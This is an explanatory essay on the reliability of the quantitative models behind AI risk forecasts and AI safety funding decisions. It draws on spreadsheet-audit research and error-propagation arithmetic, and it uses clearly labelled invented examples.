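# How reliable are the quantitative models behind AI risk estimates and safety funding decisions?

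## The models, what they are used for and how they can go wrong

A quantitative model is a spreadsheet or program that turns stated inputs into a number. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence build such models to estimate when AI systems will reach some ability, how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe, and how much good a grant for safety work does per dollar. Usually a handful of people write each model. In the field that reads the results, expected giving for 2026 adds up to roughly $1.8 billion, based on listings in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of grantmakers. That total includes some double counting where one funder passes money to another. The models are built with ordinary tools such as spreadsheets, and auditors find errors in most of the working business spreadsheets they examine.

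### Dates, probabilities and value per dollar

A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a given ability. Its inputs are one or more trends and a set of parameters, which are values the author sets from data where data exist and by judgment where they don't. Its output is a date or a range of dates. The simplest of these models takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the write-up of a small forecasting group's main program, gives an example that starts with the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, assumes it grows 4.1-fold annually, and calculates when it would reach $100 trillion, which is most of the world economy. Revenue would have to rise 5,000-fold, and six years of 4.1-fold growth multiplies it by about 4,750, so the answer is around the end of 2031.

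The group's real model is much larger. It starts from the time horizon of AI systems, as measured by the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human needs, that it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The model extends the trend in time horizons and adjusts it for changes in the growth of computing power and staff, and for the help that AI gives to its own development. It gives dates for milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. Only some of the parameters are based on data, and the group writes that the others "are intuitive guesses". Funders and policy researchers read the dates as a measure of how much time remains for safety work.

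A risk model estimates how likely a catastrophe is, or how much harm to expect. Its author typically splits the path to disaster into steps, gives each a probability and combines them. Many of the inputs come from expert opinion because there is no record of past AI catastrophes. One source of such opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see how the group answered and then revise. Its 272 participants put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or higher for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if business goes on as usual. Catastrophic harm could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

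*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) turns judgments of this kind into a working model. It starts with attacks as they would run without AI, described using a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Human experts and language models then estimate how much AI help changes each risk factor. A Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that influence it, combines these estimates into expected harm. Research groups build these models with outside help. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), thanks twenty advisers and reviewers by name and notes that their advice does not imply endorsement. The obvious users are AI companies and regulators, who have to decide how much risk is too much.

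A cost-effectiveness model estimates what a grant buys. Grantmakers and charities mostly build their own. The inputs are the cost, the chance that the project works, the size of the benefit if it does, and an exchange rate that converts different benefits into one unit. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work, but its *Cost-Effectiveness* uses an example from global health, a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimated the probability that regulators would validate the scanner, that national agencies would use it, and that lead in paint would then fall. Multiplied together, the estimates gave a 0.16% cut in the world's lead burden, or about 23,000 years of healthy life, for $350,000. The funder values a healthy year at $100,000, so each dollar buys about $6,500 of value, compared with its minimum of around $2,000.

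### A model small enough to read whole

Models of AI safety training work much like the scanner model, but they count years of research instead of years of health. Suppose a charity runs a summer course for people who want to become AI safety researchers. All the numbers here are invented.

| Row | Entry | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | staff $160,000 + venue $40,000 + stipends $200,000 | $400,000 |
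| People trained | | 50 |
| Share who enter the field | | 20% |
| Years each one stays | | 4 |
| Value of one researcher-year | | $100,000 |
| Value per dollar | 50 × 20% × 4 × $100,000 ÷ $400,000 | 10 |

Ten of the fifty students become researchers. Between them they work 40 years, worth $4 million, so each dollar spent buys $10 of value.

Now suppose the true share is 10%, and the charity got 20% because mostly successful graduates answered its survey. This is a wrong input. Every formula is correct, but the model gives the wrong answer. It should be 5.

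An implementation error is a formula or line of code that does not do what its author intended. For example, an author might write the sum of the costs and then add the stipends in a new row at the bottom, which the sum does not include. The cost cell then shows $200,000 and the model returns 20. No one will see where the error came from without clicking on the cell.

A structural error is a mistake in the equation itself. Perhaps six of the ten new researchers would have entered the field without the course. The model has no row for that, so it attributes all ten to the course, when the correct number is four. Checking the formulas against the author's intentions won't reveal the error, because they match. One could fairly call the missing row an input silently set to 100%, but readers can't see that number in a cell and dispute it.

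The last type is the reporting error, where the write-up doesn't accurately describe the model. For example, the author gets better data and lowers the share to 15%, which changes the result in the spreadsheet to 7.5, but the published summary still gives 10.

Spreadsheet researchers classify errors in similar ways. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) borrows a distinction from the psychology of human error between choosing a wrong plan and carrying out a right plan wrongly. The older scheme separated mechanical slips, such as typing the wrong number, from faulty logic and from omissions. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) broadens omissions into "modeling errors", which are faults in the overall model, including omissions. Panko also notes that when users misread a correct result, for example because of a poor label, the damage is as great as from a mistake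 in development.

Sorting errors by type matters because people catch some types far more easily than others. Panko describes a 1984 experiment in which students made 327 errors while solving mathematical problems. About six in ten were errors of execution, such as a botched calculation, and the students caught 83% of these unprompted. Skipped steps were only 9% of the errors made, but the students caught none of them, so skipped steps made up 29% of the errors that remained. Students doing exercises differ from researchers forecasting AI, but a missing row in a model is much like a skipped step because nothing on the page looks wrong. For the same reason, Panko advises examining a spreadsheet's requirements and design as well as its cells.

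The AI Futures Project reports that its earlier AI 2027 timeline model contained a bug and also assumed, without its makers noticing, that progress in AI software does not get harder as it goes on.

### What a simulated range leaves out

Few modellers would defend a single value for a parameter like the 20% share. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller instead gives a range for each uncertain parameter, and the computer runs the model thousands of times, drawing random values from those ranges each time. If the share can be anything from 10% to 30%, with all values equally likely, and the other rows stay fixed, the results run from 5 to 15, and 80% of them fall between 6 and 14.

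The simulation still runs with the broken cost formula put back in, but its 80% range is now 12 to 28, which excludes the correct central answer of 10. Every run repeats the same faulty calculation, so thousands of runs don't expose the error. They wouldn't expose a missing row either. A simulated range covers only the uncertainty the author entered, however many runs produce it.

Some models give no range. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an online essay that models AI disasters, uses one fixed value for each parameter. The essay acknowledges that this rules out an uncertainty analysis, which might materially change its results.

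In a related exercise, sensitivity analysis, modellers change one or more inputs to see how far the result moves. In the course model, halving any row above the division line halves the answer. Larger models respond less evenly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, normally assumes that each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. When he assumed a steady pace instead and changed nothing else, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. A steady pace at the faster recent rate, with a doubling about every four months, gave 2030. So the assumed shape of one curve, which the data don't do much to settle, can shift the forecast by several years. Tests like this can vary a model's structure as well as its numbers, but they compare only the alternatives that somebody has thought of.

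Forecasters who know this sometimes widen the range by hand. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, moved the median from the model's late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for "unknown model limitations and mistakes" and for shortages of training data, which are not included in the model. Lifland also moved the 90th percentile, the date by which he thinks the milestone is 90% likely to be reached, from 2062 to 2085. He based these large adjustments on judgment rather than calculation.

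### Correct sums and good forecasts

A model can pass every check of its formulas and still predict badly because its inputs are wrong. The researcher Tom Davidson built a timeline model that gave 2040 for human-level AI with the settings Davidson chose. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than those settings assumed. The AI Futures Project reports that the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated figures. A model with a bug can also land near the truth if the bug happens to offset a bad guess.

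Anyone with the file can check a model's computation today, but checking its prediction requires later events, and for many of these models no event will ever show whether the prediction was right. The date a milestone arrives will eventually show how accurate a timeline model was. But a 10% chance of catastrophe is compatible with either outcome, and nobody will ever observe how many of the summer course's graduates would have become researchers without it. For risk and cost-effectiveness models, an outsider can often verify the arithmetic and the sources of the inputs, but not much more.

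### How far funders say they rely on them

AI safety funders use quantitative models less than one might expect. Coefficient Giving notes that its methods are most developed for global health, says it may skip the full analysis for grants that are hard to model, and calls its quantitative frameworks "only tools to aid in decision-making". Modelling is difficult partly because nobody can be sure whether some grants will do good or harm. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) illustrates this with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise has no effect. The grant's expected value is 40 units, but adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm reduces it to 20. The essay reports that such doubts came up often in AI governance, and that the organisation had not yet settled what return to demand from grants aimed at the long-term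 future.

More recent pages do not show funding decisions being based mainly on a model. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) tells donors that it can typically recommend grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of its main backer, Good Ventures. It gives four reasons for this figure but no calculation. A 2024 forum post, *Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models which estimate global catastrophic risk?*, had pointed out that the organisation had spent $828 million on global catastrophic risks without publishing a detailed model of the size of those risks.

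Smaller funders describe a process closer to structured opinion. At the Long-Term Future Fund, as of 2023, one manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add their own scores, and the fund paid if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at the time. The managers tried to judge whether a grant would pass that threshold and did not try to track its cost-effectiveness explicitly. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach*, which covers that fund and its sister funds, likewise says that grantmakers might not calculate an expected value for every grant. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* lists cost-effectiveness as one of nine early questions about a proposal, and the organisation recommends a grant once at least two staff members find it exceptional.

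These are the funders' own descriptions, and unpublished spreadsheets may influence decisions more than the public pages suggest. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, reviewed Longview for the donor adviser Giving What We Can, with access to some private grant files. The review found that Longview ranked grants roughly and informally, with no clear metric or defined bar for funding.

Beliefs about timelines affect more decisions than any single grant calculation does. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, cite a forecasting site's median date of June 2033 for human-level AI as background to Open Philanthropy's strategy, though the strategy follows from stated principles. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its grantmaking in those areas gives shorter timelines as a main reason to spend more and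 decide faster. The essay attributes this change of view to rapid progress in AI, AI companies' revenue growth and daily use of the systems, and names no timeline model. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides its investigator, and a recent $10 million grant went through twelve days after the first conversation.

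## What audits of working spreadsheets have found

Few outsiders have published checks of the models that AI forecasters and grantmakers use, so the best evidence on how often such models contain errors comes from business spreadsheets. Since the 1980s, accountants, tax officials and academics have run field audits, which inspect spreadsheets in real use. In one audit 11% of the spreadsheets had errors, and in several others all of them did. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the auditors counted and how thoroughly they looked.

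### From 24% to 94%

Raymond Panko, the University of Hawaii researcher who helped devise the error classification described earlier, has been adding up the results for decades. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, put the share with errors at 24% of 367 spreadsheets, counting audits from 1987 to 2000. That average mostly reflects a single audit. In 1992 HM Customs and Excise, a British tax agency, checked 273 small-business tax returns and recorded an error only if it meant that more tax was due, which happened in 11% of them. In the other rows of the table, 54 of 74 spreadsheets had errors, or 73%. (The rows add up to 347 spreadsheets, not 367. The missing 20 match a 1993 audit by Cragg and King, who found errors in five of 20, and the average is 24% with or without them.)

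The error rate found in an audit depends heavily on what counts as an error. In 1987 Davies and Ikin examined 19 spreadsheets from ten organisations and found serious errors in four, which is the 21% in Panko's table. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reviewed each audit and reports that only five of the 19 spreadsheets had no errors, so the rate rises to 74% if errors of any kind are counted.

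Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, excludes quicker audits and counts only 85 inspections that took several days per spreadsheet. The auditors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. Commercial firms examined 75 of these: the accountants Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG, and the consultancy Mercer, whose results Lawrence and Lee published. A tax agency examined seven more. Lukasik rebuilt two in a financial modelling language, and Hicks had a team of three inspect one large capital budgeting spreadsheet.

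| Auditor | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer | 30 | 100% | Any "issue" the auditor raised on a first version |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 91% | A bottom-line value off by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 22 | 91% | "Major" errors, ones that would matter to a decision |
| HM Customs and Excise | 7 | 86% | Errors that meant more tax was due |
| Lukasik | 2 | 100% | Any cell with an original mistake |
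| Hicks | 1 | 100% | Any cell with an original mistake |

The two accounting firms set a high bar for calling a spreadsheet wrong. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, explain that Coopers & Lybrand did so only if a bottom-line value, a result that users rely on, was off by at least 5%. Even so, 91% of the spreadsheets were wrong by that standard. The same paper reports that Panko interviewed two professional spreadsheet auditors, who independently suggested that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors. Some errors of 5% or more may not be that serious, but this hardly seems enough to explain the gap between the two figures. Neither figure comes with enough detail to settle which is closer to the truth.

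It is also unclear how the spreadsheets were selected for audit. Louise Pryor, an actuary who has written about these results, points out that selection could have biased them either way. Firms may have submitted their most important files, which they had built with the most care, or the ones they already suspected. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports that the tax agency's auditors could drop a file early if serious errors looked unlikely, so the files they inspected in detail were the ones that looked riskier.

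A bigger problem with the Mercer result is that the 100% describes questions about drafts. Lawrence and Lee counted the formulas that an auditor queried with the developer on first seeing a model. Powell and colleagues found no definition of an "issue" and no account of how many issues turned out to be errors. Developers then revised each model six times on average before it was finished.

The same drafts largely determine the most quoted cell error rate, the share of formula cells that contain an original mistake. Panko and Ordway report an average of 5.2% over 43 spreadsheets. Mercer's 30 spreadsheets average 6.9%, and the other 13 average about 1.3%.

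### Fifty spreadsheets without their developers

Powell, Baker and Lawson, of Dartmouth College's business school, also ran two audits and described their methods in unusual detail. For the first, they trained students and recent graduates for about ten hours each, then gave them two pieces of audit software and an eleven-step procedure. The 50 spreadsheets came from the web and from organisations such as consulting companies, a bank, a college and an energy firm. Each audit took 3.25 hours on average. The auditors could not talk to the developers, and they sometimes let a suspicious formula pass because they couldn't be sure it was wrong.

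Powell and colleagues found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets, or 94%. They report that 4,855 of the 270,722 formulas were wrong, a cell error rate of 1.8%. But 2,111 of those had a number typed into the formula, such as a tax rate written into a calculation instead of in its own cell. This is bad practice because whoever updates the tax rate next year may miss it, though today's answer can still be right. Without these cells, the error rate is 1.0%. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007) gives a range of 0.8% to 1.8%, depending on how one defines an error.

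The spreadsheets varied widely around the average. One contained 1,711 of the 4,855 wrong cells, while the median among those with errors was 41. Copying also raises the count, because when a developer copies a mistaken formula across a row, every copy counts as a wrong cell. The average mistake covered ten cells.

Pryor asks whether published error rates refer to all cells, to formula cells or to unique formulas, meaning those left after removing copies. In the 50-spreadsheet audit, the median file with errors had seven separate mistakes, and the median file overall had between 105 and 193 unique formulas, depending on the software used to count them. That is very roughly one mistake for every 15 to 28 unique formulas, or 4% to 7%, counting mistakes in typed-in numbers. The same files can therefore give a rate of 1% or of several percent, so anyone who applies a cell error rate to another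 model needs to know whether it is based on all cells, formula cells or unique formulas.

### Twenty-five spreadsheets with their developers

For the other audit, the Dartmouth researchers worked with the spreadsheets' developers. They recruited five volunteers from each of five organisations: two consulting companies, a large financial services firm, a manufacturer and a college. They asked each volunteer for one spreadsheet that the volunteer had built within the past year and understood well. Two researchers audited each file independently and pooled their findings. They then went through every suspicious item with the developer and classed it as an error, a poor practice or no error. This time they mostly ignored numbers typed into formulas. They corrected the errors one at a time and recorded how much the value of the most important affected cell changed.

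The auditors raised 381 issues. After the interviews, fewer than a third of these (117) still counted as errors, and they were in 16 of the 25 spreadsheets. If the same share of Mercer's issues were errors, its 6.9% would fall to about 2%, though Mercer's auditors may have been more reluctant to raise issues.

Most of the confirmed errors did little damage:

| Effect of correcting the error | Errors |
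|---|---|
| No change | 47 |
| Less than 10% | 47 |
| From 10% to 100% | 15 |
| More than 100% | 4 |
| Changed a value that started at zero, so no percentage exists | 4 |

Errors that had no effect were often formulas that pointed to the wrong cell when it held the same number as the right one. The largest error in dollar terms was more than $100 million. Powell and colleagues suspect that developers watch for and fix errors in the results they care about, so the remaining errors are mostly in parts of the file that nobody uses.

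The results look worse when counted by spreadsheet. Eleven of the 25 contained an error that changed a number, and at least nine had one that moved a value by 5% or more. The four errors of over 100% were in four different spreadsheets. Nine in 25 is 36%, the closest available comparison with Coopers & Lybrand's 91%. If anything, 36% overstates the share with a bottom-line error, because in many cases the error affected only the cell it was in. The researchers had expected each spreadsheet to lead to a few key results, but many calculated hundreds or thousands of numbers that no other cell used, so the researchers had to judge which cell to measure.

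Powell and colleagues call the sample representative, though not strictly random. That seems optimistic, because people who volunteer a recent file that they understand well will probably bring a better one than average. Errors may therefore be more common in business spreadsheets generally.

### The firm with no errors

The errors were far from evenly spread among the five organisations.

| Organisation | Spreadsheets | Without errors | Issues raised | Confirmed errors | Errors that changed a value |
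|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial firm and manufacturer | 10 | 2 | 201 | 40 | 25 |
| College | 5 | 2 | 115 | 70 | 41 |
| First consulting company | 5 | 0 | 60 | 7 | 4 |
| Second consulting company | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Two spreadsheets at the college accounted for 66 of the 117 errors, while two others, from offices a few miles away, had none. All five spreadsheets from the first consulting company had errors, but in three of them none of the errors changed a result.

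The two auditors confirmed no errors in the five spreadsheets from the second consulting company. Powell and colleagues describe it as a small firm with highly educated staff and a culture that demands excellence, and they call its spreadsheets "works of art". The result is unlikely to be luck, since 16 of the 20 spreadsheets from the other four organisations had errors, and at that rate the chance of five clean files in a row is about 1 in 3,000. But the result is less striking than that figure suggests, because the firm was singled out as the best group after the fact. Its files may also have been simpler than the rest, and the auditors may have missed errors.

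Still, the result fits poorly with Panko's view that people cannot work without error however hard they try. Panko argues, mainly from research into other kinds of work, that experience beyond about six months on a task does little to lower a person's error rate. Some direct evidence comes from a spreadsheet experiment by Panko and Sprague, in which business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development experience did not make significantly fewer errors than undergraduates. But the experienced students' cell error rate was 1.1%, against 2.2% for the undergraduates, and with only 17 experienced students the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

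In the Dartmouth audit, more important spreadsheets were not always better built. One of the best scheduled doctors and nurses at a medical practice, where the worst likely result of an error was somebody working two shifts in a row. Spreadsheets that a financial firm used to calculate billions of dollars in tax were hard to understand and prone to error. This is only the researchers' impression, since they did not measure how much was at stake in each file, but it is a reason not to assume that a model was built carefully just because a large grant depends on it. When the researchers asked developers what had kept them from building better spreadsheets, the most common answer was time pressure. Others had inherited the file or had let it grow without designing it.

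### How Panko and Powell read the evidence

Panko calls the research "substantial, compelling, and unanimous" and sees the errors found in audits as ordinary human error. People who write, calculate or program make mistakes in roughly 1% to 5% of their steps. In four large collections of industrial software inspections, 1.9% to 3.7% of lines were faulty. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people building spreadsheets alone got 3.9% of cells wrong on average. A large spreadsheet has so many linked formulas that, at rates like these, at least one bottom-line value is very likely to be wrong, so on this view the 94% is about what one should expect.

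Powell and colleagues think the averages are too weak to support a numerical estimate. Their critical review points out that three of the seven sources behind the 94% and 5.2% figures are unpublished, and that most give little or no information about what the auditor counted as an error or how the auditor looked for errors. They also distrust the laboratory rates, because an experimental spreadsheet is usually a small file that one person builds quickly and nobody uses again, whereas a team may work on a business spreadsheet for months and correct it as they go. After their own audits, Powell and colleagues warned against claims that rest on "rough averages and casual research". They still say their own results suggest that errors are common.

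The two sides agree that errors are common. Even among files that volunteers picked themselves, 16 of 25 had errors that the developers accepted. The two sides disagree about how often an error spoils a result that somebody uses. The 25-spreadsheet audit is the better evidence on this question, because the researchers corrected each error and measured what changed. Panko's 2016 table omits both Dartmouth audits. A smaller audit by Clermont and colleagues had similar findings to Powell's. They examined three large workbooks at one industrial firm and, as Powell and colleagues recount, marked 1,832 cells as errors, of which only 241 were quantitative, meaning they gave a wrong number. They found no wrong result big enough to have seriously hurt the company.

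The sample of 25 spreadsheets was small, though. Even if it had been random, finding 11 with an error that changed a number would be compatible with a true share of about 27% to 63%. That range is well short of near certainty, but far too high for anyone to assume that an unchecked spreadsheet is right.

The Dartmouth team's two results, errors in 94% of spreadsheets and then in 64%, show how much the method matters. In the first study, the auditors counted typed-in numbers as errors and had nobody to ask about them. In the second, they mostly left out typed-in numbers and let developers explain what looked odd. Asking developers removes false alarms, but it may also remove some real errors, since developers have an interest in defending their files. More thorough audits raise the error rate. Cragg and King's single auditor spent about two hours on each spreadsheet and found errors in a quarter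 of them, while the commercial auditors took days and found errors in almost all.

### What the auditors could not see

All these rates leave out a large part of what can go wrong. Powell and colleagues knew in advance that reading a spreadsheet would not reveal whether its developer had set up the problem correctly, and they say such errors may matter most. Hardly anyone had recorded where the data came from, so they couldn't check most of the inputs, and even the original developer would have struggled to do so.

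The auditors of the 50 spreadsheets may have missed some omissions, since they recorded only 13 among 483 separate mistakes, or under 3%. Panko reports that when he and Halverson gave people a written problem with a known solution, 31% of the errors were omissions. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the field auditors counted an omission only when a factor was missing from an existing formula.

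In practice, a field audit mostly measures implementation errors and reveals little about structural errors or bad guesses. If a model is built largely on judgment, an audit that found no errors in the formulas would still leave most of the doubtful material unchecked.

### An old number in a new headline

The press release *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (August 2024) presented the familiar figure as a new finding. It was based on a literature review, *Spreadsheet quality assurance*, by Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023). They searched 35 journals and magazines and eight conferences and found 122 papers on the subject, but did not audit any spreadsheets themselves. They mention the 94% once, in their introduction, and cite a 2007 paper by Panko and a 2009 paper by McDaid and Rust. They wrote only that the spreadsheets contained "faults", which became "critical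 errors" in the headline. The number almost certainly goes back to the same 85 or so spreadsheets from the 1990s and early 2000s, about a third of them Mercer's drafts.

In 2015 Hermans and Murphy-Hill analysed a much larger set of spreadsheets, from the energy company Enron, released through legal proceedings. It includes 9,120 files with formulas and, as Panko notes, more than 20 million formula cells. Nobody volunteered these files or sent them to an auditor, which avoids one source of bias. But their developers are not available to explain them, which matters because auditors in the 25-spreadsheet audit dropped more than two thirds of their suspicions after talking to the developers.

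In 2016, Schmitz and Jannach published a paper on finding errors in the Enron files. Other researchers have used the collection to study how people build spreadsheets. *The use of Charts, Pivot Tables, and Array Formulas in two Popular Spreadsheet Corpora* (2018) covers three features that people use to present results, and notes that almost no research had examined whether these features are associated with more errors.

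### How sure developers are of their own work

Developers tend to think their spreadsheets are better than they are. Panko describes an experiment he ran with Featherman in which people built a spreadsheet and then estimated the chance that they had made an error. The average estimate was 18% and the median was 10%, but 86% of them had made an error. When Panko later told the class this and asked who thought they were among the successful 14%, well over half raised their hands.

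These were students, and the evidence from workplaces is less direct. Pryor quotes an actuary who claimed that "none of my spreadsheets has ever had a bug in it". During a 2005 webcast for the accounting firm Deloitte, Panko asked an audience of finance professionals how many of their important financial reporting spreadsheets their companies tested. About 16% said nearly all. Panko and Ordway believe that most people who say this mean they look the spreadsheet over, which is much less thorough than checking it cell by cell.

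The developers in the 25-spreadsheet audit seem to have been more relaxed about errors than falsely confident that they had none. Most had done no real testing, but many were not very surprised when the auditors showed them a problem. Some already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" and had left it alone because the answer looked correct or close enough. Powell and colleagues think developers have a sense of how accurate a spreadsheet needs to be, but leave open whether that sense is reliable.

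Caulkins and colleagues asked 45 managers whether spreadsheet errors are a significant threat to decisions. Of the 44 who answered, 25 agreed, according to Powell and colleagues. Ten others used spreadsheets to inform decisions but weren't particularly concerned.

Panko and Ordway suggest why overconfidence lasts. A firm that never tests its spreadsheets never learns how many errors they contain, and so sees no need to test. Large errors in a budget soon show up when it is compared with actual spending, so only small ones are likely to go unnoticed. But when a firm models something new, such as buying another company, even a large error may not be obvious, and if the purchase goes badly, managers can blame events that nobody foresaw. Estimates of AI catastrophe, or of what a safety grant achieved, are much more like the model of a purchase than like a budget.

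## From business spreadsheets to AI models: how a mistake reaches the final number

Auditors count the wrong cells in a spreadsheet, but a model's users rely on a few final numbers. A short formula from probability theory relates the rate of cell errors to the chance that a final number is wrong. Spreadsheet researchers use it to explain how an error rate of 1% or 2% per cell can lead to wrong results in most large spreadsheets. The formula needs several corrections before anyone applies it to an AI forecast.

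### The chance of at least one mistake

Suppose a final number depends on n formula cells, and the author gets each one wrong with probability e. Any single cell is then right with probability 1 − e. If a mistake in one cell makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n are right is 1 − e multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − e)^n. The chance of at least one mistake is the remainder:

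E = 1 − (1 − e)^n

| Cells | e = 1% | e = 2% | e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 25 | 22% | 40% | 72% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 99% |

Most people underestimate how fast the chance of a spreadsheet error grows with the number of formulas. According to *Thinking is Bad*, many people who hear that 5% of formulas are wrong put the chance of an error in the whole spreadsheet at 15% or 20%, but ten formulas are enough to make it 40%. The paper's text incorrectly gives this chance as the error rate raised to the power of the number of formulas, which for ten formulas at 5% would be about one in ten trillion. The table beside it has the right figures.

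The n in the formula should count unique formulas, because copying a formula down a column doesn't give the author another chance to make a reasoning error. *Correctness is not enough* (Pryor, 2008) lists six spreadsheets with between 3,245 and 144,378 formula cells but only 37 to 351 unique formulas. If each unique formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a spreadsheet contains at least one error ranges from 31% to 97%. Counting every cell would make an error almost certain even in the smallest spreadsheet. Pryor found these predictions difficult to test because identifying a wrong formula requires knowing what it should do, and few of the spreadsheets Pryor reviews come with a specification.

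### Where the formula misleads

Real mistakes are concentrated in some spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues confirmed 117 errors in the 25 spreadsheets they studied, an average of 4.7 per file, yet nine files had none. If the errors had been spread at random, fewer than one file in a hundred would be free of them. Some of the gap arises because the files differed in size, but some is probably because some builders were more careful than others.

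When errors are clustered, fewer models contain one than the average error rate suggests. Suppose nine authors in ten get 0.2% of their formulas wrong and the tenth gets 8.2% wrong, for an average of 1%. About 26% of their 100-formula models would contain a mistake, compared with 63% if every author had a 1% error rate. The tenth author's models would have about eight mistakes each. Calculating from the average rate therefore overstates how many models are faulty and understates the number of errors in the worst ones.

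The formula also gives every cell the same error rate. *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models* (Bregar, 2008) shows the same calculation built with five cells and with nine. At a 1% error rate per cell, the chance of an error is about 5% for the five-cell version and 9% for the nine-cell version. But the five-cell version may well be riskier, because one of its formulas has six cell references and three levels of nesting, while the cells in the nine-cell version are all simple. Bregar concludes that the error rate should vary with the complexity of the cell.

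Only about a fifth of the errors in the 25 spreadsheets changed a value by 10% or more, or changed a zero to another number. If the same fraction held elsewhere, a 1% error rate per cell would mean a 0.2% rate of such errors. The chance of at least one in 100 cells would then be 18%, compared with 63% for errors of any size.

Authors remove some mistakes before anyone else sees the model, sometimes because a strange result prompts them to look. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested how much a strange result helps people find mistakes. Working with the World Bank, they put a trap in a data exercise taken by 1,036 applicants for research jobs there. The applicants analysed an invented trial of a teaching programme, and a file that came with the data explained that a score of 99 meant the score was missing. The programme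 had roughly no effect, but anyone who left the 99s in found one. For half the applicants, chosen at random, the first false effect was positive, like the results of six real trials they had just read about. For the other half it was negative.

Among applicants who had already shown that they could run a regression, 7.8% noticed the 99s when the result looked normal. An odd result raised that share by about 1.4 percentage points, but the evidence for the increase is thin. The comparison that Ferman and Finamor had planned gave an increase of 1.0 point, which was far from statistically significant. The 1.4-point estimate relies on a second comparison that they added later, and its significance is borderline. Applicants who had scored well on the earlier questions caught the problem more than twice as often as the rest, but there was no sign that an odd result mattered less to them.

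The clearer finding is that about nine in ten of the job applicants missed the error even when it contradicted everything they had just read. Their task was short, and a forecaster who spends months on a model has more chances to notice an error. Still, suspicion alone seems to be an unreliable way to catch errors. In the 1984 experiment on students' mathematics, too, routine checks often found problems that the students had not suspected.

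To the extent that this filter works, it mainly catches mistakes that give surprising results. A forecaster whose program gives the year 2300 for human-level AI will look for the bug, but one who expects 2031 and gets 2033 has little reason to. Any mistakes left in published models are therefore more likely to give results that match what the forecaster already believed.

### Sums, products and growth

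The effect of an uncaught mistake on the final number depends on the arithmetic around it. In the invented summer course, the cost was the sum of three items. If the author types $4,000 for the $40,000 venue, the total falls from $400,000 to $364,000, and the value per dollar rises from 10 to about 11. This tenfold error changes the answer by only about a tenth because the venue is a small part of the total. The same error in a larger item has a larger effect, so typing $20,000 for the $200,000 of stipends would raise the value per dollar to about 18.

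The benefit side of that model multiplies its inputs together, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. If the author types 40 instead of 4 for the number of years each researcher stays, the value per dollar goes from 10 to 100. The entry doesn't look absurd, because 40 years could be a whole career.

Small errors also compound when a model multiplies its inputs. A risk model that multiplies six probabilities, each 20% too high, gives about three times the correct value (1.2^6 ≈ 2.99). If each probability is instead too high or too low by chance, the errors partly cancel, and the typical result is off by a factor of about 1.6. A pessimist or an optimist who estimates all six is likely to get the larger error, because their errors tend to go in the same direction.

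With compound growth, an error in the growth rate distorts the estimate more as time passes. Suppose a quantity doubles every eight months, but the modeller enters seven. After one year the model's estimate is 16% too high. After five years it is 2.1 times the true value, and after ten years it is 4.4 times the true value.

Timeline models run this calculation in reverse, from a target to a date, so an error has a different effect. Suppose an AI system can complete one-hour tasks, the target is tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours), and the doubling time is seven months. The target is 7.4 doublings away, so the model puts it 52 months ahead. If the starting measurement was ten times too high, the target is really 3.3 doublings further away and will be reached 23 months later than forecast. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) likewise says that a tenfold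 error in its measurements would shift arrival dates by only about two years. The shift is smaller when growth is faster. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, and at that pace a tenfold error shifts the date by one year.

So an error that would overstate a grant's value tenfold moves a timeline model's forecast date by only a year or two. This lower sensitivity to error is an advantage of timeline models, though two years is a lot when the date is only four or five years away.

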